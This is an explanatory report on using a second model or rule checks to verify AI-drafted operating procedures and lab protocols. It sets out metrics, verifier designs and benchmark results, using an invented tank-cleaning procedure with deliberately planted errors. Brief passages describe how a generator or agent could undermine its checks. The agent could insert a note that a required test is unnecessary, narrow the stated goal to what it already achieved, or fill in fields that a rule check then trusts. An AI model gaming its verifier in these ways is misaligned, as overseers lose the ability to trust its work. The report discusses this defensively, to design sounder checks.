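# Checking AI-written operational procedures with a second model

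## What is a generate-then-verify pipeline, and how is its success measured?

A generate-then-verify pipeline produces a document in two stages. A language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to write text on request, drafts the document. A separate model or program then checks the draft before anyone relies on it. Developers already use this method for computer code and mathematics, and have begun to use it for procedures, which are ordered sets of written instructions that people or machines follow. Examples include a plant's operating procedure, a laboratory protocol and the batch record a factory follows to make a medicine.

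The generator is the model that writes the procedure. The verifier is the model or program that checks the draft and accepts it, rejects it or lists its faults. Release is when the procedure goes to the person or machine that will carry it out. *Dual-Agent Framework for Cross-Model Verified Translation of Natural-Language Protocols* (2026) describes a small pipeline for a robotic laboratory. One model turns a written protocol into robot commands, and a different model checks them (for instance, that the robot attaches a pipette tip before it handles liquid). The robot starts only when the commands meet every criterion. Checking a draft with a different model is called cross-model review, and having the generator check its own draft is called same-model review.

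People also use the word "verification" for much looser practices, such as a model rereading its own answer. In *VReAct*, a design for AI agents, Afoud and Wu (2026) set four conditions for verification. First, the verdict must come from a component other than the one that produced the work. A fresh call to the same model with restricted input can qualify, though they prefer a separate model. Second, the controlling program must enforce the verdict, so that the generator cannot ignore it. Third, each verifier must examine one level of the work, such as a single step or the whole plan, so that a rejection shows where the fault arose. Fourth, retries must be limited, and the system must deliver nothing once they run out. Afoud and Wu tested the design only on question answering, but the conditions fit procedures well. They also distinguish model judgement from ordinary program logic that gives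 the same verdict each time on the same input, which this report calls a rule check. A rule check is repeatable but can still be wrong, because it passes any fault that its rule does not cover.

A domain is high-consequence when a wrong step can injure people, spoil a medicine or damage a plant before anyone notices. Timing matters as much as severity, because a mistake such as leaving acid in a tank can affect the next batch before anyone corrects it. Regulators have long treated written instructions as part of the protection against such harm. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992), a rule from the US workplace-safety agency, addresses workers' exposure to toxic chemicals, fires and explosions. *§ 68.69 Operating procedures*, a chemical-accident rule in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, requires plant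 operators to write clear instructions with steps for each phase of operation, from initial startup onwards.

### An invented example: cleaning a tank

Suppose that a factory makes liquid medicines in a steel tank and cleans it between products. The factory, the procedure and all its numbers are invented. A generator writes these twelve steps:

1. Check that the tank is empty and close the inlet valve.
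2. Rinse the tank with 200 litres of water.
3. Drain the tank.
4. Put on gloves, apron and face shield.
5. Prepare 150 litres of sodium hydroxide solution at 20 per cent.
6. Heat the solution to 70 °C.
7. Pump all 200 litres of the solution through the spray head for 20 minutes.
8. Drain the tank.
9. Add an appropriate amount of citric acid to 150 litres of water.
10. Pump the acid solution through the spray head for 10 minutes and drain the tank.
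11. Dry the tank with filtered air.
12. Sign the cleaning record and label the tank "clean".

The text reads smoothly but has four errors. The factory's own standard sets the sodium hydroxide at 2 per cent, so the solution in step 5 is ten times too strong. Steps 5 and 7 give different figures for the same quantity. Step 9 is so vague that the operator has to guess what to do. A water rinse is missing between steps 10 and 11, so acid dries onto the tank wall. Under eCFR's *§ 211.67 Equipment cleaning and maintenance*, the purpose of this kind of cleaning is to prevent contamination that would alter a drug's safety, strength or purity. Step 9 also breaks the same rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2009), which requires a description of methods, equipment and materials "in sufficient detail".

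*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a system that repairs laboratory protocols before anyone runs them. Li and colleagues planted four kinds of error in 2,000 biological protocols: a wrong value or material, a missing step, an inconsistency between steps, and an ambiguous instruction. Researchers plant errors on purpose so that they know where the errors are. Li and colleagues also collected 259 cases of natural error, meaning error that arose during writing, from protocols by teams in iGEM, a synthetic-biology competition.

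A fifth kind of error is an omission that the text doesn't reveal. Suppose the previous product was a potent hormone, and the factory requires a laboratory test of a swab from the tank wall before anyone labels the tank clean. If the generator was never given that rule, every step could be correct and consistent and the procedure would still be unfit for use. Something close to this happened at a small US drug maker. According to FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the owner told inspectors that the AI agent had never mentioned a legally required validation of the process. A verifier that sees only the draft is unlikely to catch such an error. It must get the requirement from another source, which is one reason why OSHA guidance calls complete and accurate process information a necessary resource for those who develop operating procedures.

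Researchers do not all define errors the same way, and this affects the scores. *BioPRM* (Shao, Ling and colleagues, 2026), a verifier for biological protocols, sorts errors into wrong actions, wrong objects, wrong parameters and unmet states. Under this scheme, the missing rinse would probably count as an error at step 11, which assumes a rinsed tank. Step 9 might not count as an error, because an unspecified parameter is not an error in itself under this scheme, although it is under Li and colleagues' scheme. The same verifier output on the same twelve steps could therefore score differently under the two schemes.

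### Why checking might be easier than writing

A generate-then-verify pipeline is based on the expectation that a model can judge a procedure better than it can write one. One decent reason to expect this is the difference between recognising a fact and recalling it, which Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) describe in *The Future of Facts*. A model can confirm that Paris is the capital of France with one yes-or-no decision, but to name the capital unprompted it has to pick the right words from its whole vocabulary. When the researchers trained models from four open families on made-up facts, the models consistently learned to verify the facts before they could generate them.

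Another reason is that the generator has to search. For the tank procedure, it had to choose a chemical, a strength, a temperature, a duration and an order that fit together. Someone checking step 5 compares a number with a limit. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) explains formally that any verifier can serve as a generator if one keeps proposing candidates and testing them, so the gap between the two is the work of searching. Whether one can avoid that search in general is the P versus NP problem, which remains open, though most computer scientists expect that one cannot.

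Both arguments assume that the verifier has been told where to look. A verifier given twelve steps usually hasn't been told which one is suspect, so it has to search for faults, and accepting the draft amounts to concluding that there are none. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that errors in proofs are easier to confirm than to find, and that models that fail to locate an error can often correct it once told where it is. Its verifier therefore uses one agent to propose errors and another to reject the false ones. The earlier *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) measured separately how well a model could produce an answer, judge it and criticise it.

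Omissions are harder to find. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, had models review answer keys in which the researchers had planted either a wrong extra entry or a gap. In the headline count, the models noticed the extra entries six to seven times as often as the gaps. After subtracting the alarms that models also raised on intact keys, the detection rates were 0.30 for extra entries and 0.09 for gaps, and the second is statistically hard to tell from zero. Answer keys differ from procedures, where an omission such as a missing rinse can leave a clue in the next step. The missing swab test leaves no clue, so the comparison seems fair in that case. The same models made almost no errors when they turned a compact rule already in the prompt into a working program. "Sodium hydroxide never above 2 per cent" is a rule of that sort.

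Valid alternatives create the opposite risk, that a verifier rejects too much. A verifier has to accept every acceptable procedure, including those that use a different detergent or a longer rinse, whereas a generator needs to produce only one. In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 19 models to write checking programs for 222 software tasks, in which AI agents call tools, change records or repair code. Depending on the model, the programs rejected 79.2 to 96.3 per cent of the invalid solutions but accepted only 21.1 to 70.2 per cent of the valid ones. Many of the failures came from programs that rejected every solution. Because the models wrote these programs in advance, the percentages are weak evidence of how well a model would check a cleaning procedure by reading it directly. Such a model could still easily make the same underlying mistake of treating the solution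 it expects as the only permitted one.

In mathematics and software, a proof checker or a test suite can often settle whether an answer is correct. The tank procedure has no equivalent. Shao and colleagues note that experimental outcomes are usually unavailable at the time of checking, and that a difference from one reference protocol does not show an error when legitimate alternatives exist. The verifier must then rely on what it has learned, which may be out of date. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer when asked but still confirmed the old one as correct too. The study tested isolated facts, not instructions. But if a factory lowered its limit from 5 to 2 per cent last year, a verifier with the same problem could accept either figure.

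The argument that checking is easier than writing is therefore strong for the mismatched quantities in the tank procedure, and for the concentration if the verifier has the limit, but weak for other errors. *Rubric Curriculum RL* states the general point that, where no exact check exists, selecting work with a verifier raises its expected quality but guarantees nothing about any single piece.

### Counting what a verifier finds

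Suppose, in another invented example, that the generator writes 100 procedures of twelve steps each, and that 60 of the 1,200 steps are wrong. A verifier checks every step.

| | Step is wrong | Step is correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier flags the step | 45 | 57 | 102 |
| Verifier lets the step through | 15 | 1,083 | 1,098 |
| Total | 60 | 1,140 | 1,200 |

The base rate is the share of steps that contain an error before checking, here 60 of 1,200, or 5 per cent. Recall is the share of those errors that the verifier finds, 45 of 60, or 75 per cent. The other 15 are misses. A false alarm is a correct step that the verifier flags as wrong. It flags 57 of the 1,140 correct steps, a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. Precision is the share of flags that point to real errors, 45 of 102, or 44 per cent, so more than half of the flags are false alarms.

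Plain accuracy is a poor guide when most steps are correct. This verifier gives the right verdict on 1,128 of 1,200 steps, or 94 per cent, but accepting every step without reading it would score 95 per cent. The same problem occurs in published tests. In the test set of Shao and colleagues, 1,342 of 11,701 steps are wrong, so always answering "correct" scores 88.53 per cent.

F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), which is low if either of them is low. Here it is 56 per cent. F1 is convenient for ranking models, but it gives a miss and a false alarm the same weight. A second verifier that found only 30 of the 60 errors and raised 18 false alarms would have the same F1 but miss twice as many errors. It might be the better choice for checking a letter to a customer, but it is hard to see why anyone would choose it for a procedure involving hot sodium hydroxide.

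Precision also depends on how good the generator is. If *b* is the base rate, *r* the recall and *f* the false-alarm rate, then precision equals *br*/(*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*). If the generator improves until only 12 of 1,200 steps are wrong, the same verifier finds 9 errors and raises about 59 false alarms, so precision falls from 44 to 13 per cent. Benchmarks with planted errors tend to have high base rates. In Shao and colleagues' test set, 1,304 of 2,649 protocols, almost half, contain an error. Results from such a set will overstate the verifier's precision in a factory whose drafts are mostly sound.

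The false-alarm rate also depends on whether it is counted per step or per procedure. If the verifier wrongly flags 5 per cent of correct steps, and these false alarms are independent, a twelve-step procedure with no errors has a 46 per cent chance of at least one flag. If any flag blocks release, the pipeline will send back nearly half of the error-free procedures of that length.

### Errors found, errors left, harm avoided

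Recall measures errors found. The people who will use the procedure care more about the errors left in the released text, and the two can come apart, because somebody still has to repair what the verifier found. Li and colleagues score the two separately. On protocols with a missing step, GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, named the right kind of error in 79.6 per cent of cases, but its repairs earned only 39.0 points out of 100. (Two other models awarded the points, by comparing the meaning of each repair with that of a reference, since valid repairs differ in wording.)

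Repairs can also introduce errors. Suppose that, in the invented example, the generator corrects 36 of the 45 errors found but spoils 5 correct steps in responding to the 57 false alarms. The released procedures then contain 60 − 36 + 5 = 29 errors, a reduction of about half, although the verifier's recall was 75 per cent. Adding a second verifier may remove fewer of the remaining errors than its own recall would suggest, if it misses the same ones as the first (correlated misses).

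Harm avoided is another separate measure, because some errors do more harm than others. An operator who finds 150 litres where the procedure specifies 200 will probably stop and ask. If the procedure omits a rinse, the operator has no reason to stop, and the acid goes into the next medicine. A verifier that caught every mismatched quantity but missed every omitted rinse might have respectable recall and prevent very little harm. Estimating harm requires knowing, for each remaining error, how likely someone is to carry it out without noticing and how bad the result would be.

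Neither of the two protocol studies attempts this. Li and colleagues did not measure laboratory outcomes, and Shao and colleagues present their verifier as support for expert review and do not claim it can certify that an experiment will succeed. Direct measurement would take many runs where accidents are rare. If one cleaning run in 10,000 caused an injury and a verifier halved that rate, a conventional trial would need about 470,000 runs with the verifier and as many without it to show the difference reliably.

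## How does a draft procedure get from generator to release?

After the generator writes the twelve steps for cleaning the tank, the people who run the pipeline have to decide what the verifier sees, what it must report, how the draft gets corrected and who may release it. These choices limit what even a very good verifier can find.

### What the verifier sees

A verifier can receive the draft, the original request, documents about the plant, and guidelines for the field. Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026), in *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, measured how much guidelines help. Their system checks AI agents that diagnose hospital patients. It retrieves clinical guidelines for the agent's final diagnosis and asks a language model whether each step, such as a blood test or a scan, agrees with them. It then turns the answers into a probability that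 the diagnosis is correct.

The researchers tested the system on three abdominal diseases and measured how often it would rate a correct diagnosis above an incorrect one (AUROC, on which guessing scores 0.50). It scored 0.63 with a blank in place of the guideline, 0.76 with a short abstract and 0.86 with the full text. Using three guidelines per case raised the score to 0.91. When a case was still uncertain, the system fetched another guideline and compared the agent's steps with guidelines for rival diagnoses, which raised the score to 0.95. The comparison with rival diagnoses guards against steps that would fit almost any diagnosis. The tank procedure could have a similar problem, since it might agree with general advice on alkaline cleaning and still break this factory's rules.

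Half the diagnoses in the test were deliberately wrong, and the test included no written procedures, so the figures won't transfer to procedure checking. The direction of the results probably still applies, because a model is unlikely to know a plant's own limits unless someone supplies them.

Some material is better kept from the verifier. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier for AI agents that carry out computer tasks. One of its models lists the requirements for the finished work. That model receives the task and the state of the computer before the agent starts, but not the agent's result or its account of the work. With access to those, the model could be led to narrow the goal to something the agent had already achieved, such as "the provided tests pass". Similarly, a generator could weaken the check on the tank procedure by adding a note that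 no swab test is necessary. Afoud and Wu propose a tighter restriction, under which each model check receives only a piece of work and the part of the specification it must meet.

### Choosing a checker for each requirement

A rule check suits a requirement such as the 2 per cent limit on sodium hydroxide. A simulator can test whether a laboratory robot can carry out a command. A model or a person needs to judge whether an instruction is clear enough to follow, and a person probably needs to decide whether to allow a new cleaning agent.

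People who write their own requirements can sort them in advance into those a rule check can settle and those that need judgement. Requirements from outside may be too numerous for that, so people may want a model to sort them. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) tested whether models can. Rhodes split rules into single conditions and asked four models whether a fixed procedure could settle each one from stated facts, without interpretation. Such a procedure can settle whether logs were kept for 24 months, but not whether a disclosure was adequate. A model over-claims when it assigns a rule check to a condition that needs judgement. This is more dangerous than the opposite mistake, which wastes a call to a model, because it lets the pipeline approve work that nobody has judged.

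Among 73 conditions from the rules of one deployed credit agent, GPT-4o wrongly said that a rule check would do for 71 per cent of those that needed judgement. Claude Sonnet made this mistake on 62 per cent, Llama 3.1 on 46 per cent and Claude Opus on 29 per cent. On 231 conditions from the EU AI Act and guidance by FINRA, which oversees US securities firms, GPT-4o was the most cautious of the four and made this mistake on only 1 per cent. A team that chose GPT-4o for its caution on legal text would therefore have chosen the worst of the four for the credit rules. Asking all four models gave limited protection. When they agreed that a rule check would do, they were right 97 per cent of the time on the regulatory text but only 83 per cent on the credit rules, where they tended to make the mistake together.

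The credit result is based on a small sample. Only 24 of the 73 conditions needed judgement, so the 95 per cent intervals are about 35 points wide. Twenty of those 24 also needed a rule check, and counting them as checkable would leave only four. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 are also old models, although a newer reasoning model that Rhodes added later did worse, at 92 per cent. None of the conditions came from an operating procedure.

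The likely cause seems to apply to procedures. The credit rules looked mechanical because they named data fields, such as one that records a customer's consent. The agent fills in that field itself, so a rule check on it confirms only what the agent wrote. Step 1 of the tank procedure, "Check that the tank is empty", could end in a tick box with the same weakness.

Rhodes's alternative is to write the rule check first and then test it. The pipeline accepts the check only if it reads facts that the agent cannot write, gives a different verdict when those facts change, and gives the same verdict when a program rewords the record. If a condition's check fails these tests, a model judges the condition instead. On the credit rules, this method admitted 20 conditions, three of them wrongly, whereas the unanimous vote admitted 41, seven of them wrongly. The share of wrong admissions was nearly the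 same (15 against 17 per cent). In a factory, the cleaning standard rarely changes, so people can simply sort the requirements once, before any model is involved.

Models can still help people find new rule checks. In a trial by Afoud and Wu, a model caught an answer that was only an unfilled placeholder, though all seven rule checks for answers had passed it. Afoud and Wu could then write a rule for this error in three lines of code.

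### What the verifier returns

The simplest output from the second model is a score, but a reviser can't tell from a score what to fix. Scores may not even separate good work from bad. When Sun and colleagues ran an existing scoring verifier on 180 attempts at computer tasks, 139 of the scores fell between 0.45 and 0.55. Shao and colleagues' verifier for biological protocols gives a verdict on each step, which at least shows where the problem is. The reviser also needs the reason for each verdict, along with the evidence so that anyone who doubts the verdict can check it.

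Sun and colleagues built Agent-as-a-Verifier, a system that attaches evidence to every verdict. One model restates the finished work as a set of claims, and another lists the checks that each claim needs. A third looks for flaws in the list, such as a way for every check to pass even if the claim is false. Other models propose how to perform each check, run it, and review whether the result is conclusive. An ordinary program combines the results, and no model can award a pass.

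Checks that crash or cannot run never count in the draft's favour. The program reports one of five verdicts, shown here with invented examples from the tank procedure.

| Verdict | When the program gives it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | Every required check held, on conclusive evidence | Strength, volumes and rinses all match the factory's standard |
| Supported | Every required check held, but some evidence is limited | A simulation of the spray head covered only a few flow rates |
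| Partial | Every check that ran held, but at least one could not run | The residue limits are in a database that the verifier cannot open |
| Unverified | A check or its review failed to finish, or the only evidence is a record of the agent's own actions | The program that reads the factory's standard timed out |
| Refuted | The verifier has a conclusive counterexample | Step 5 specifies 20 per cent and the limit is 2 per cent |

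Sun and colleagues tested the system on 89 computer tasks, each with five attempts by an AI agent. In 36 tasks some attempts passed and others failed, so the choice of attempt mattered. The system ranked a passing attempt first in 30 of those 36. The scoring verifier did so in 24 when it used the same model, and in about 28 in its best published result. Some of this margin may come from ties, because a task counted as a success if any attempt tied for first had passed, and a five-verdict scale produces ties more readily than a continuous score.

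In two of the six failures, the system verified a failing attempt because its checks relied on a state that the agent itself had produced. In two others, it refuted the only passing attempt because it read one clause of the task too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks. All of these failures could also happen when checking a written procedure.

The system can also report problems while an agent is still working. With this feedback, an agent completed 73 of 87 computer tasks instead of 63, but took about ten times as long. Sun and colleagues did not give the unaided agent the same amount of computation, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the feedback and how much from the extra computation.

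In one of the computer tasks, a program passed the benchmark's own tests, but the verifier tried 4,083 inputs until it found one on which the program broke the stated requirement. Anyone can confirm the failure by rerunning the program on that input. The tank procedure has no such test, so the evidence would have to come mostly from documents, calculations and simulations, and "partial" would probably be a common verdict.

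### Revising the draft

LabCompiler, which Li and colleagues built to prepare laboratory protocols for people and machines, has an unusually detailed revision stage. It starts from the goal of an experiment and a written protocol, and works in rounds:

1. A model diagnoses the protocol by marking suspicious passages.
2. It repairs them with the smallest change that would remove the fault.
3. The system verifies the repaired version against the original protocol.
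4. If the version fails, the original, the repaired version and the objections go back for another repair, for at most 12 rounds.

The third step always compares the repaired version with the original, not with the previous attempt, so needless changes are less likely to accumulate from round to round. A repaired version fails if it drops or alters valid content without justification, if its steps, materials and quantities are inconsistent, or if it fills a gap with an assumption that the available evidence doesn't support. Some of these are rule checks, which a model cannot override by reporting that it has finished.

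The system gives each version one of four statuses: accepted, returned for revision, unresolved, or in need of clarification. A protocol that still fails after 12 rounds is unresolved and goes no further towards automated execution. The same happens if an ambiguity prevents the system from working out what the protocol requires. A lesser ambiguity stays in the protocol as an open question for a person. In the tank procedure, "an appropriate amount of citric acid" would probably stop the process unless a source document gave the amount. For each accepted change, the system records the problem, the evidence and the correction, so a reviewer can trace how the text changed.

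The whole LabCompiler system runs on one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so by the definitions used here it combines same-model review with rule checks. Li and colleagues state that "verified" is an internal status and not proof that a protocol is scientifically correct.

### How good the repairs are

Li and colleagues tested the system on their 2,000 protocols with planted errors, 500 for each kind of error. GPT-5.5 and Gemini-3.1-Pro scored the repairs, giving 2 points for a complete repair, 1 for a repair with a minor flaw, and 0 for a repair that left the error in place or added a serious new one. The researchers converted the average to a scale of 0 to 100.

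They also tested a version of LabCompiler with a memory. Before the test, this version tried to repair 400 other protocols with planted errors, compared its repairs with the correct texts and stored the lessons as notes. In the table, the number before the slash is the percentage of errors named correctly, and the number after it is the repair score. Codex is OpenAI's coding agent, here running GPT-5.6 Sol.

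| Kind of error | DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | Claude Opus 5 | Codex | LabCompiler | LabCompiler with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing step | 69.8 / 37.3 | 78.4 / 38.9 | 81.8 / 39.3 | 80.0 / 39.1 | 93.8 / 44.4 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 37.0 / 23.7 | 47.4 / 25.3 | 48.8 / 30.5 | 49.6 / 30.6 | 64.2 / 35.3 |
| Wrong value or material | 49.0 / 35.0 | 79.4 / 61.2 | 76.8 / 59.8 | 78.8 / 54.0 | 85.6 / 63.9 |
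| Inconsistency between steps | 47.4 / 47.7 | 54.4 / 56.2 | 49.2 / 57.4 | 59.2 / 64.0 | 66.8 / 72.4 |
| Mean | 50.8 / 35.9 | 64.9 / 45.4 | 64.2 / 46.8 | 66.9 / 46.9 | 77.6 / 54.0 |

LabCompiler did much better than its underlying model, but without its memory it repaired protocols no better on average than Codex. Repeated checking accounts for part of the improvement. On a sample of 400 protocols, the full loop scored 47.0 and a single round of diagnosis and repair scored 40.9. The extra rounds added 10.4 points for inconsistencies between steps and 9.1 for wrong values or materials, but only 3.3 for ambiguous instructions and 1.7 for missing steps. This makes sense if the later rounds mostly compare parts of the text with one another, because a missing step may leave little to compare.

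Even the best version left many faults in place. The system named the error correctly in 93.8 per cent of cases, but it scored only 44.4 for repairing missing steps. Since a complete repair earns full marks, at most 44.4 per cent of those repairs were complete. In the tank procedure, the system might correctly report that a step is missing between steps 10 and 11 but then add the wrong one.

The low scores for ambiguous instructions may reflect behaviour that one would want in a factory. Li and colleagues created these errors by removing a detail, for example by changing "500 µL of PBS" to "an appropriate amount of buffer". If nothing else in the protocol gives the amount, the right response is to ask a person, as LabCompiler's own rules require. But the scoring gives no points when the fault remains, even if the system correctly asks for the amount.

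On the 259 iGEM protocols with natural errors, LabCompiler without its memory named 54.4 per cent of the errors correctly and scored 45.8 for repair. With its memory, the figures were 76.8 per cent and 55.5, compared with 43.6 per cent and 39.5 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone. The memory was built without the iGEM protocols, so lessons from planted errors seem to help with natural ones. Li and colleagues describe the system's advantage as larger on natural errors, but compared with DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone, this is true only for naming the error (33 points, against 27 on planted errors) and not for repairing it (16 against 18). The experts who assembled the iGEM set kept only protocols with one identifiable main fault and a defensible correction, which leaves out messier cases.

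The scoring looks reasonable overall. Biologists who did not know which system had produced each repair rescored 30 per cent of the responses, and their totals came within two points of the models' totals. The totals could be this close even if the biologists and the models disagreed about individual repairs. One of the two scoring models, Gemini-3.1-Pro, was also one of the systems being tested.

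A larger gap is that every test protocol contained exactly one target error. The results therefore give no false-alarm rate and don't show how often LabCompiler would damage a sound protocol. They also don't show how well it would handle a draft like the tank procedure, which has four errors that might interact.

### Turning text into actions that equipment can check

After revision, LabCompiler converts the protocol into a sequence drawn from 26 standard actions, such as transferring liquid, incubating a sample or spinning it in a centrifuge. An instruction to add dye to every occupied well on a plate becomes 17 separate transfers if 17 wells are occupied. Each action is linked to the sentence it came from. If the text gives no number, the system leaves the value out rather than inserting a default.

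The system then groups related actions and looks for a suitable machine among 45 laboratory devices. It checks each command against the device's limits. One centrifuge, for instance, accepts speeds from 100 to 3,000 revolutions per minute. If the device has a simulator, the system also runs the generated code in it. Otherwise, it compares the command with a registered description of what the device accepts. Work that no device can do becomes an instruction for a person.

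Li and colleagues tested this stage on 100 protocols, which experts had divided into 643 units of work. LabCompiler correctly assigned 74.7 per cent of the units to a suitable device or a person. For 63.3 per cent of the units meant for machines, it produced code that passed the device checks. Two models also scored the code on whether it still carried out the intended experiment, and it received 53.8 out of 100.

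Device checks are much better at finding commands a device can't carry out than commands it can carry out but that are wrong. Li and colleagues give a change from 37 °C to 4 °C as an example of a planted error. One of the incubators on their list accepts anything from 4 to 50 °C, so the wrong temperature would pass the check. Similarly, a pump could probably deliver 20 per cent sodium hydroxide as readily as 2 per cent.

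### When the loop stops, and who releases the procedure

A loop without a limit can run forever if the verifier requires something that no draft can provide. Afoud and Wu saw this in a small trial in which AI agents answered questions that required several searches. A model that checked the agents' plans rejected all five, typically because a plan did not guarantee that two things were the same. Rewriting did not help, because no plan can guarantee what a search will find. Their design limits retries, which ends such a loop, and the system then reports which level failed.

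The trial had 47 runs and used a small model with eight billion parameters. Agents without checks answered none of ten questions and kept going until something outside stopped them. Agents with rule checks answered eight and declined the other two. The ten were five questions asked twice with identical results, so four out of five is a fairer description. Rule checks led to eight of the nine corrections. However, the agents with rule checks also had a safeguard against repeating the same action, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that this alone might explain why the agents stopped.

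One of their questions also shows why a pipeline needs to check the steps together as well as individually. The agent's second step returned a person where the third step needed a region. Each result passed its own check, but no check compared the two. Checking the tank procedure one step at a time could likewise miss the mismatch between 150 and 200 litres.

The last decision is whether to release the draft. In *Requirement-Bound Verified Commissioning* (İşcan, 2026), a rule check made this decision, and the generator could only propose plans for setting up sensors in machines. The pipeline had to determine from a written requirement which quantity a sensor measures and whether its signal counts as positive or negative, since a reversed sign can make a control system unstable. A small language model proposed a plan when a simpler program could not interpret the requirement. The rule check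 released a plan only if both the quantity and the sign followed from the requirement.

Of the tasks that reached the model, 22 had no valid answer because the text lacked a fact or contradicted itself. The model presented a finished plan for 21 of them, and the rule check rejected all 21. Across all 144 tasks, the check released 83 plans, none of them wrong, although İşcan later recorded one wrong release among 146 outside the benchmark. These figures support using something other than the generator to decide what is released, but they don't show that a rule check could judge a whole procedure. Each task involved only two facts, and when İşcan replaced the model's proposals with an empty plan, the pipeline released the same 83 tasks.

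When a fact was missing, the pipeline could ask the user one question, and 74 of the 83 releases came after such a question. The user in this test was simulated and always answered correctly. When İşcan tried wrong answers, the pipeline released a plan in 169 of 431 combinations of task and wrong answer. The rule check could reject a wrong answer only if the written requirement independently ruled it out. If a supervisor told the tank pipeline that the sodium hydroxide limit was 20 per cent, a check of this kind would accept step 5 unless it also had the factory's standard.

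## How many planted errors do verifier models find?

Where no rule check applies, the pipeline relies on a model to find errors in a procedure. To measure how well models do this, researchers usually plant errors. They take a procedure they believe is sound, change it in one place and see whether the model finds the change.

### How researchers plant an error

Li and colleagues followed a separate rule for each kind of error in their LabCompiler test. To create a missing step, they deleted one complete operation that a later step depended on and changed nothing else except the step numbers. To create a wrong value or material, they replaced the original with an incompatible one. To create an inconsistency, they changed a later mention of a sample or quantity so that it no longer matched an earlier step, but the altered sentence still had to look plausible on its own. They made about 4,000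 altered protocols and kept 2,400 after automated checks. Biologists then reviewed a fifth of the test protocols to confirm that the planted errors were real.

With a natural draft, experts would have to find every error before anyone could score a verifier, and any error they missed but the verifier found would count as a false alarm.

*LABBench2* (2026) gives the model a large hint. Experts planted an error that would clearly ruin the experiment, described the bad result and asked the model for the one error that explained it. TroubleshootingBench, a test in OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), has a similar design and uses protocols that are not available online. Someone who checks the tank procedure before release has no failed batch to explain, so these scores are weak evidence of how often a verifier would notice an error without a hint.

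### BioPRM, a verifier trained on planted errors

Shao and colleagues ran the most detailed test without such a hint on BioPRM, their verifier for biological protocols. BioPRM is a process reward model, so it scores each step of a piece of work and not only the finished result. It receives the scientist's request and the complete protocol, with every step reduced to an action, a list of objects and a list of parameters. For each step, it combines a representation of the text so far with a representation of the whole protocol to estimate whether the step is wrong and what kind of error it contains. It also separately estimates whether the protocol contains an error anywhere.

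The protocols came from a public collection called SciRecipe and from two protocol websites. Language models put them into the structured form, planted the errors and proposed the labels. Two people with biological expertise independently reviewed each protocol from the websites, but the SciRecipe protocols received no further manual review.

Training had two stages. Shao and colleagues started with a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, that already had training in writing protocols. In the first stage, it learned all three judgements from 22,423 labelled protocols. The second stage continued this training and added 10,586 matched pairs, each made up of a sound protocol and a copy with one field of one step changed. If *d*₊ is the model's error score for the sound version of that step and *d*₋ its score for the altered version, each pair adds a penalty proportional to

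log(1 + e^−(*d*₋ − *d*₊)).

The penalty is large when the model finds the sound version more suspicious, and shrinks towards zero as the altered version's score moves ahead.

The second training stage raised F1 for steps only from 76.39 to 76.92 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance because the researchers trained each version only once. When they continued training without the pairs, F1 fell to 73.99 per cent, so the pairs may mainly have stopped the extra training from doing harm. Access to the whole protocol mattered more, as the first-stage model lost 3.2 points of F1 on steps without it.

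The test set had 2,649 protocols with 11,701 steps. The table compares BioPRM with some of the other models, which Shao and colleagues prompted to judge each step and, separately, each whole protocol. VersaPRM, in the last row, is a process reward model that other researchers trained on reasoning in many fields. All figures are percentages.

| Verifier | Recall, steps | False alarms, steps | Recall, whole protocols | False alarms, whole protocols |
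|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioPRM | 70.27 | 1.61 | 79.60 | 9.37 |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 50.59 | 2.66 | 50.57 | 9.52 |
| GPT-6-luna | 56.64 | 8.37 | 75.22 | 42.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.56 | 10.61 | 75.51 | 50.00 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 59.46 | 18.15 | 72.97 | 35.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.51 | 4.24 | 9.13 | 4.83 |
| VersaPRM | 51.04 | 13.74 | 87.04 | 77.84 |

BioPRM's rates correspond to finding 943 of the 1,342 wrong steps and flagging 167 of the 10,359 correct ones. GPT-6-luna and Claude Sonnet 5 found more than half of the wrong steps, but their verdicts on whole protocols were much less useful because they rejected 43 and 50 per cent of the sound ones, respectively.

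BioPRM gives each step a score between 0 and 1 and flags the step if the score reaches about 0.76. Shao and colleagues chose this threshold because it gave the highest F1 on a separate set of protocols. A factory that handles hot sodium hydroxide would probably want a lower threshold, which would find more errors and raise more false alarms.

### Is the comparison fair?

BioPRM had a large advantage because it learned from thousands of errors made by the same process as the test errors, while the other models had only written instructions. This training clearly helps on this test, since Llama-3.1-8B, the model family BioPRM comes from, found only 10.51 per cent of the wrong steps with prompting alone.

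But the benefit of training may not extend far beyond the material used. VersaPRM rejected 77.84 per cent of the sound protocols. Med-PRM, a verifier for medical reasoning, found 2.91 per cent of the wrong steps when used in its original format. When the researchers adapted it to the task, it rejected nearly every sound protocol. BioPRM would probably have similar trouble with a tank-cleaning procedure.

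The published percentages don't fit Shao and colleagues' description of all the models running on the same test set. Recall, false-alarm rate and precision together determine what share of the steps was wrong. For BioPRM and Llama-3.1-8B that share is 11.5 per cent, which matches the full test set, but for GPT-6-luna it is 9.4 per cent. The smallest test that reproduces all of GPT-6-luna's percentages has 265 protocols and 1,200 steps, 113 of them wrong. The full test has 2,649 protocols, so the researchers probably ran GPT-6-luna on a tenth of it. Claude Sonnet 5's percentages fit a test of 224 protocols. This number might be smaller because the researchers scored the models they reached through online services only on valid responses.

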